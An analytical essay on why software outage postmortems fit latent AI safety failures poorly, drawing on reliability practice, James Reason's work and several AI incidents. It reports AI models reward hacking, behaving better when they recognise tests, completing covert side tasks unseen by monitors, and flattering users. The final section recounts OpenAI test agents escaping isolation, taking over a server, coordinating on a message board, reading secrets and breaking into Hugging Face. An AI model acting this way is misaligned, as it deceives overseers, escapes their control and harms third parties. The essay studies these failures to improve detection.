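# Limits of outage-style postmortems for latent AI safety failures

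## What is an outage-style postmortem, and what is a latent AI safety failure?

In the software industry, a postmortem is a written review of a service failure. After a website or other online service goes down, the engineers who run it reconstruct the timeline, identify the contributing causes and assign repairs. AI developers, who run online services too, have adopted the practice and now also use it when one of their models misbehaves.

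An outage is hard to miss because pages stop loading, alarms sound and users complain. A latent failure in an AI model is a fault that is already present but has had no effect that anyone has noticed. For example, a model may answer questions correctly for months while having a tendency to deceive under conditions that have not yet come up, or a skill for doing harm that no tester has looked for. Outage postmortems start from a visible event, so some of their assumptions may not hold for latent failures.

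### How an outage postmortem works

The standard account comes from Google, whose site reliability engineers (the staff who keep its services running) published their methods as a book. The chapter on the subject, Google's *Postmortem Culture*, defines a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the steps engineers took to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up work that should stop it from happening again. Writing one takes time, so teams do not do it for every hiccup. They agree beforehand on triggers, the conditions that oblige them to open an investigation. The common ones are:

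- downtime or degraded service that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- intervention by the on-call engineer, the person on duty to answer alarms, for instance to withdraw a new release or reroute traffic
- a resolution time above a set threshold
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand

Anyone with a stake in the service may also ask for a postmortem when none of these criteria applies. Only the monitoring failure criterion covers a fault that the alarms missed, and even then somebody must have found the fault first.

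Google's companion workbook also has a chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, which opens with a typical case. Engineers were routinely taking a rack of machines out of service. A bug in the maintenance automation, combined with rate limits that were too loose, took thousands of servers offline at once while they were carrying live traffic, which slowed responses for users. Tighter limits would presumably have reduced the damage from the same bug, which is why a postmortem looks for more than one contributing cause.

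At Etsy, an online marketplace, the people involved meet to debrief and build the timeline together, according to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*. They then draw lessons and recommendations from the timeline, and the recommendations become action items. Google's book includes a made-up sample, which its publisher, O'Reilly, hosts as *Example Postmortem*. In the sample, traffic surges and triggers a hidden bug, monitoring software detects a high rate of server errors and pages the on-call engineer, and the team redirects traffic and adds ten times the capacity. The team then gives each repair a type (such as "mitigate" or "prevent"), an owner and, where one exists, a bug number. The underlying leak had caused failures before the surge, but too few for anyone to notice under ordinary traffic. Software engineers are thus quite familiar with latent faults, but in the sample they notice the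 fault only when it causes an outage.

Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team kept the key data, described the impact completely, analyzed the causes deeply enough and gave the repairs the right priority. Google writes that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." Finished documents go into a shared repository, where other teams can read them and look for patterns. Google credits the practice with fewer outages, though the chapter has no figures to support this.

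### Why the review is blameless

Google's postmortems are blameless, which means they are used to find out how the system made an error possible, not to punish the person who made it. The idea came to software from healthcare and aviation. John Allspaw set it out for software engineers in a May 2012 essay on Etsy's engineering blog, which he later reposted on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He drew on Sidney Dekker, a writer on human error, who uses "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that an organisation gets rid of error by getting rid of careless people. Dekker's alternative is a just culture, which tries to balance safety and accountability.

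Blamelessness is mainly a way of getting information. Investigators need to know what each engineer did and when, what effects the engineer saw, and what the engineer expected and assumed. Only the engineer can supply most of this, and an engineer who expects a reprimand has reason to leave things out. Allspaw describes a cycle in which punishment lowers trust, engineers stop volunteering details, managers lose sight of how the work is really done, latent faults stay hidden, and further errors become more likely. He argues that a person would not have taken the action that led to an accident unless it had made sense to them at the time, so investigators should find out why it did.

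Engineers are still partly accountable, since Etsy expects whoever made the error to help design the remedy and teach colleagues how to avoid it. Google also rewards candour in public. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he withdrew it. He received applause and two bonuses from colleagues.

All this rests more on reasoning about incentives and on practitioners' experience than on measurement. In *Human error*, though, the psychologist James Reason (2000) reports that investigators in aviation maintenance judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless. If that is typical, punishment would be the wrong response to most errors. But some acts remain blameworthy, and a just culture in Reason's sense requires a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Without it, people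 will not trust the organisation enough to report their mistakes or their near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason had already described hidden faults like those in Allspaw's circle. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, written after 1980s disasters including the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways in which people contribute to accidents. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots or control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until local circumstances trigger it. They typically come from designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff, and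 are present well before anyone could recognise an accident in the making.

At Zeebrugge the crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. The ship was also undermanned, the crew was overworked, and management was pressing hard for a tight docking schedule at Dover. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, gives a more everyday example. Someone programs an infusion pump incorrectly in a hospital where the use of several types of pump makes such mistakes more likely.

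By 2000 Reason was writing about latent conditions and picturing a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. A latent condition, such as an untrustworthy alarm, can leave a hole open for years. Reason concluded that people can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, even though the exact form of the next active failure is often hard to foresee. Figures from the nuclear industry suggest that this effort is worthwhile. An analysis of 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984 identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them.

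The earlier paper is more open about how much this conclusion assumes. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in the body, and conceded that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". The metaphor would be useless if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. Making it workable would require general indicators of a system's health, and evidence that they are connected with accidents across many different systems. Most organisations had a channel for reporting accidents, but few had one for information about latent failures.

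### How a model acquires its behaviour

Reason's latent failures begin with people's decisions and actions. In an AI model, the fault can also lie in behaviour that nobody decided on, because of how developers build models. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a model learns from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Researchers still understand trained models poorly. They cannot tell from the weights what a model will do in a new situation, though they might be able to from ordinary program code.

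In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also learn the wrong lesson from a score it deserved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

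Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers read it to look for misbehaviour, since a plan to cheat may appear there before the model acts on it. But the chain of thought is an incomplete record. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. Anthropic does defend the weaker claim that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

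Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the record of one run, including the model's outputs, calls to outside tools, reasoning and intermediate results. A transcript may end with the model saying that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation, so investigators have to check the outcome separately. Because outputs vary between runs, a single transcript also shows only one of the things the model might have done.

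### Three kinds of latent AI safety failure

A **misaligned disposition** is a model's tendency to act, under certain conditions, in a way its developers did not intend, whether or not those conditions have occurred. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model saved late in a training run that aimed at capabilities received a user's request for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of data alongside the request revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4. Without that block, it would presumably have given an odd number and raised no suspicion. A model that behaves well for the right reasons and one that does so only to get reward can look identical when their outputs are being graded.

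That test used a training snapshot, and it does not show how common such dispositions are in released models. But developers do miss them in practice. Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles in its tasks, and Anthropic admits that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but the staff could not tell from this how the model would behave in real use.

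**An unrecognised dangerous capability.** A capability is something a model can do, whatever its inclinations, so even a perfectly obedient model can do harm if someone asks it to. Developers can produce a dangerous capability without aiming for it. According to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking ability arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic recognised this ability and limited the model's release. If its testers had not looked for it, the ability would have been a latent failure until somebody used it. Bengio and colleagues say a dangerous capability could go undetected before release, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

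Some failures begin with an error in the developer's own training or testing procedures that weakens later oversight. While preparing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic had trained two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same error in place.

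The error does not resemble an outage, because a model trained with it can be as useful to customers as one trained without it. Any damage is to the evidence that developers get from reading the model's chain of thought. When the grader can see the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to leave out what developers are looking for. This is close to what Reason meant by a latent condition, which is a hole in a layer of defence made by people far from any accident. The error can also hide a misaligned disposition.

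Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. One test requires a model to carry out a secret side task without giving itself away. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may or may not have contributed to that rise. Anthropic holds that the errors it found in developing the model pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident in which Anthropic accidentally exposed a model's chain of thought to the training signal, and takes the repetition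 as evidence that the company's processes are inadequate.

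## Which assumptions of outage practice fail for AI models, and which hold?

Ordinary outage practice would not have required anyone to look for the training error that exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought. That practice depends on assumptions that engineers rarely state, because most of them hold for websites. Engineers expect to notice a failure quickly and to be able to undo it by returning to an earlier version. They agree on what correct service is, look for the cause among recent changes, and conclude that the repair worked when the service works again.

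Any of these assumptions can be false when the fault is a disposition or a capability. But several held in three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which users could see that a model's answers had changed.

### Someone will notice the failure

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on reliability, limits monitoring software to three kinds of output. Alerts call for immediate action, tickets call for action within days, and logs are kept for diagnosis. Google expects that "no one reads logs unless something else prompts them to do so." This works for a website because a failing server returns errors, which software can count. When a model deceives a user, it returns an ordinary answer at ordinary speed, so the monitoring counts the request as a success. The transcript contains the evidence, but it is a log, and nothing prompts anyone to read it.

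Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% elsewhere. This was partly because the services were young. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. But when a model returned a bad answer without any error, the report often came from users. The figures are old, and Microsoft may have better monitors today. They also cover only incidents that somebody noticed. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point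 out that many depend on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract most attention over the most likely or most severe.

Developers test models before release partly to find what monitoring would miss. But a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that had a misalignment rate near zero on evaluations but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. More realistic tests help somewhat. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a realistic software environment mostly did not give the test away, but the tasks still could.

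Tests can also understate a capability. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, so a model that fails a task in testing may still complete it in use.

If nobody can count on noticing a failure, developers have to search for failures without waiting for an event. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested one way to do this at OpenAI. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. A grading model estimated how often each known kind occurred, and after release the team repeated the measurement on real traffic to check the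 forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The audit would have found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before that model was released. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts.

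Its forecasts of the rates were less dependable. The team expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses but later measured 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. The team also set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about one response in 33,000, so it could miss anything rarer. A disposition that depends on conditions absent from the earlier conversations would not appear at all.

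### Engineers will notice it soon

Google judges emergency response mainly by mean time to repair, the average time a team takes to restore a system. Its engineers found that working from a prepared playbook improves this time about threefold compared with improvising. That improvement matters when an alarm sounds within minutes of a failure. If a disposition has been present in a model for five months, the developer gains little by repairing it in one day instead of three.

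Long delays also happen in ordinary software. Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, describe a mistaken cut to one service's resources in 2021 that was pending for weeks before it took effect and caused an outage. That outage gave investigators a date to work back from. The start of a model's disposition is harder to date, because the disposition may form gradually during training and have its first effect only when users find a new use for the model. Stored versions of the model would help, because staff could run the same test on each and find the earliest one that fails.

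Limiting how much a model is used between searches for faults would be a more useful target than fast repair. A developer could require one search before its own staff start using a new model, another before release, and more at fixed intervals afterwards. This would limit the detection delay, at least for faults the searches can find. Anthropic recognized the risk from Mythos Preview late, which is a reason to run the first search early.

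### Rollback restores the earlier state

Google recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back the change when a problem appears. Engineers at Microsoft's generative AI services do the same, and Chen and colleagues found that rollback resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents they studied in depth. A developer can also roll back a model by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that developers build tools for "rollback to known-safe checkpoints".

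Developers can't easily tell which checkpoints are safe. If a disposition has gone unnoticed for a year, the older checkpoints may have it too, and they passed the same tests that missed it. The fault may also have spread to newer models, because developers often train them partly on text that earlier models wrote. Going back to an old checkpoint does not fix that text.

Some harm also cannot be repaired. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with older high-risk industries, which improved gradually by learning from accidents. That process might not work if the accident is a biological attack or the loss of control over an autonomous system. Withdrawing a model with a dangerous capability stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

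A developer can pause access to a model before working out which version, if any, is free of the fault. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes OpenAI doing something similar with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access. It restored access, still in limited form, after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

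### There is an agreed measure of correct service

In Google's system, the business chooses an availability target for each service, and the error budget is one minus that target. A service with a 99.99% target may fail 0.01% of the time, and its developers can use that allowance for risky launches. Everyone can tell whether the service is within its budget.

An error budget is hard to set for a model's behaviour. People will disagree about how much flattery is too much. The obvious budget for sabotage is zero, but a developer can't confirm a rate of zero by sampling. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no sabotage, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a true rate of about 3 in 10,000, even if they recognise sabotage every time they see it. Google's engineers have met the same problem outside AI, and write in the USENIX article that error budgets do not suit losses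 that must never happen, such as privacy breaches.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) proposes comparing a model before and after a change and reporting the smallest difference the test could detect. This measurement needs no agreed target. Suppose a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. The rise may be noise, because the model's answers vary each time and the AI model that grades them makes mistakes.

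Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Kaplan then trains the model further on data with a known share of harmful advice to learn how the measurement responds to a real change. When the test finds no change, the result includes a bound on how large a change it could have missed. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

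The experiments also show how a single agreed score could mislead. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small and can reason before it answers. Kaplan trained it on medical advice, making a growing share of it subtly harmful. With up to three quarters of the advice harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the model became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its tests and then misbehave for a customer who had changed one setting. In a preliminary run, a combined score for seven traits did not move even though two of the traits clearly shifted.

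Kaplan deliberately damaged two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large commercial models. The questions were also recognisably test questions. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested.

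### A recent change caused the fault

Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes in a live system. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, new software releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration changes another 31%. Asking what changed is therefore usually a good way for an engineer to start investigating an outage.

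In *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy*, a blog post for practitioners, Pan argues that AI teams should ask what shifted rather than what they changed. The share of bad outputs can rise even when the team has deployed nothing, for instance because a supplier has updated the model without changing its name. Engineers who have to name a change then tend to blame the prompt, since there always is one and it is never perfect. Pan's argument rests mostly on experience, but Williams and colleagues have data that point the same way. In the ChatGPT traffic they studied, rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of the variation during a deployment may, however, come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation.

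A disposition can also come from training that seems unrelated to its symptoms. Kaplan describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then asserted, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. In another, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned reward hacking on coding tasks became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. To explain either result, investigators would need the model's training history, including the rewards, data and saved checkpoints, because a list of last week's changes would not help. A capability may not come from a faulty change at all. For example, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general training that worked as intended.

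### Restored service shows that the repair worked

Engineers can see that a website works for its users again when its pages load, but when a model stops misbehaving on a test, the cause may be gone or the model may have just learned to do well on that kind of test. Kaplan reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat but kept misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent. To check a repair, a developer would at least have to test the model in situations the repair did not cover.

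### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised that account as thin, but he compared the longer one to "a good outage postmortem", although the incident was a personality bug rather than an outage.

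OpenAI's response also followed outage practice. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version in full, which took about 24 hours. The rollback gave users a model with more balanced responses, but it could not undo anything they had done because the newer model encouraged it. The older version may also have been sycophantic, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

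The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

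OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A written standard was therefore not enough. OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

### Anthropic's three bugs

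Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is closer to an ordinary outage postmortem, because the faults were in the systems that run Claude and not in the model. On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

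Meanwhile, on 25 August, Anthropic had deployed a misconfiguration that corrupted some output. For example, it could put Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. At about the same time, a change to the software that selects each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely word. All three faults were active at the same time for about a week, until engineers reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September. They fixed the other two between 4 and 16 September, except that one cloud platform was still waiting for its routing fix.

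Users had begun to complain in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

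The compiler bug was itself a latent failure. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a different fault in the same part of the code and unknowingly masked the compiler bug too. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then came and went, depending on which operations had run before it and even on whether debugging tools were on. The recent change was a useful clue, but the bug was at least eight months old.

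Anthropic had a reference for correct service, because the same model on a properly configured server shows what the answers should be like. That reference is missing when the fault is a disposition of the model itself. The company has since built evaluations that better distinguish a working setup from a broken one, but this did not prevent a similar episode the next year. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three overlapping product changes in March and April 2026 that again produced a confusing mixture of symptoms, while the model's weights were unaffected.

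### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The habit was mostly harmless, but it came from training, so it is the closest of these cases to a misaligned disposition. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of it to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that did not seem especially alarming at the time.

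Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, some months later, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words.

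The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI attributes this to the habit spreading in training, and says later rounds may have reinforced it by reusing text the models had written. A search of the training data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

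OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins. The instruction therefore hides the disposition from most users without removing it from the model.

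### How the assumptions fared

| Assumption | Sycophancy | Degraded answers | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Yes | Yes, but early reports looked like ordinary complaints | Yes, but it did not seem alarming |
| Soon | Two days after the rollout finished | About three weeks until an investigation | Four or five months from first sighting to cause |
| Rollback works | Yes, in about a day | Yes, where engineers tried it | No, the successor had learned the habit |
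| Agreed measure | A written standard with no test | A standard with tests that were too noisy | Word counts, once staff knew the words |
| Recent change | Yes, though several at once | Yes, with an older bug underneath | No, a training reward whose effect grew over several releases |
| Restored service proves repair | Not shown, for lack of a test | Mostly, though one suspected case never recurred in testing | No, an instruction suppresses it |

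Rollback held up best. It worked whenever the fault had arrived in a single identifiable release, but it could not fix the goblins, which came from training. Correct service was hard to measure in all three incidents, including the one in which the model itself was sound.

In each case, people reading the answers noticed something wrong before any evaluation detected it, because flattery, stray Thai characters and goblins are easy to see in the text. If a model would deceive only under conditions that have not yet come up, its answers so far contain no sign of this for readers to notice.

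## What happened at OpenAI when a service outage was the first alarm acted upon?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.) OpenAI meant these agents to work separately and without internet access, but they had been getting round both restrictions since May, and staff had noticed more than once. OpenAI interrupted its tests only in early July, after the agents overloaded an internal server and made it unavailable.

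Engineers restored that server within about two days and fixed the flaw they had found in it. The agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

### Two early warnings

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. They involved a shared package server, an internal store from which agents could install software without going to the internet themselves. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes, added their own, and were soon using the server as a message board. On 26 May, agents first reached the internet through the server.

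Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not explain in the report what the team did next. On 11 June the company started training a new experimental model that it wanted to be highly persistent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives that date, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could use the same server, so its agents could read what earlier models had left there.

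The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they kept using it for another week.

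### The outage and the rebuild

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. While restoring service, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that showed someone or something had taken control of the server. They opened a security incident and took the server offline, keeping its storage as evidence. They also revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator control and limited the requests agents could make. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker that day and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

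As an outage response, this was quick and fairly thorough. Service came back in a little over a day, and the engineers repaired a security flaw that they could have missed if they had only restarted the machine. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was some evidence that the repair had worked.

Agents reached the internet again by another route just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That afternoon they were also leaving messages on the server again, in a new form. Most of this activity came from the persistent model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were open.

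### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks began looking for help outside OpenAI. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed, and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in. The persistent model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.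 The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI had already released to the public.

These numbers are approximate. The investigators found most of the agents by searching for transcripts that mentioned the main board, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI models, which sometimes made mistakes. They looked at almost nothing from before 7 July, so the figures leave out the agents that used the message board in May and June.

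Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package server. This time the responders began stopping the tests, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of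 the attack. Willison points out that this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. The 19 July alert concerned what the agents were doing to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the events at Hugging Face. It's unclear when the company would have made the connection if the agents had left its systems alone. Hugging Face might have made it first, since its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

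### How long did detection take?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were running the attack. Tom's Hardware reported that the company took ten days to tell Hugging Face. The week presumably runs from the end of the attack on 13 July, and the ten days from its start on 11 July to OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. But both counts begin with the attack, which was the last and most visible part of the failure.

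The table shows the number of calendar days from several earlier points to 5 July, when responders recognised a compromised server, and to 20 July, when they first connected OpenAI's agents with Hugging Face.

| Starting point | Date | Days to 5 July | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file an agent is known to have written to the server | 20 April | 76 | 91 |
| First message asking other agents for help | 12 May | 54 | 69 |
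| First internet access through the server, with a team noticing at about this time | 26 May | 40 | 55 |
| Training of the persistent model begins | 11 June | 24 | 39 |
| Monitoring alert traced to the test | 27 June | 8 | 23 |
| Internet access returns after the rebuild | 8 July | n/a | 12 |
| First data taken from a Hugging Face server | 11 July | n/a | 9 |

The 91 days in the first row are too harsh a measure, because writing a file to a server is a minor failure that nobody could have been expected to react to. The 26 May row is fairer, because by then agents were breaking two explicit restrictions. A team at OpenAI noticed almost at once, so there was hardly any delay if detection means that somebody saw the problem, but a delay of 40 or 55 days if it means that the people responsible recognised it.

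OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, though OpenAI has since tuned its monitoring methods on this kind of behaviour, and they may do less well on a failure nobody has seen before. An alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert and a largely correct diagnosis, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for when staff must escalate a problem or pause a run.

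### What the rebuild left in place

OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the wiping of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild. The responders dealt with a flaw, some stolen access and a broken server. They did not set out to stop the agents from communicating, because the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been doing it.

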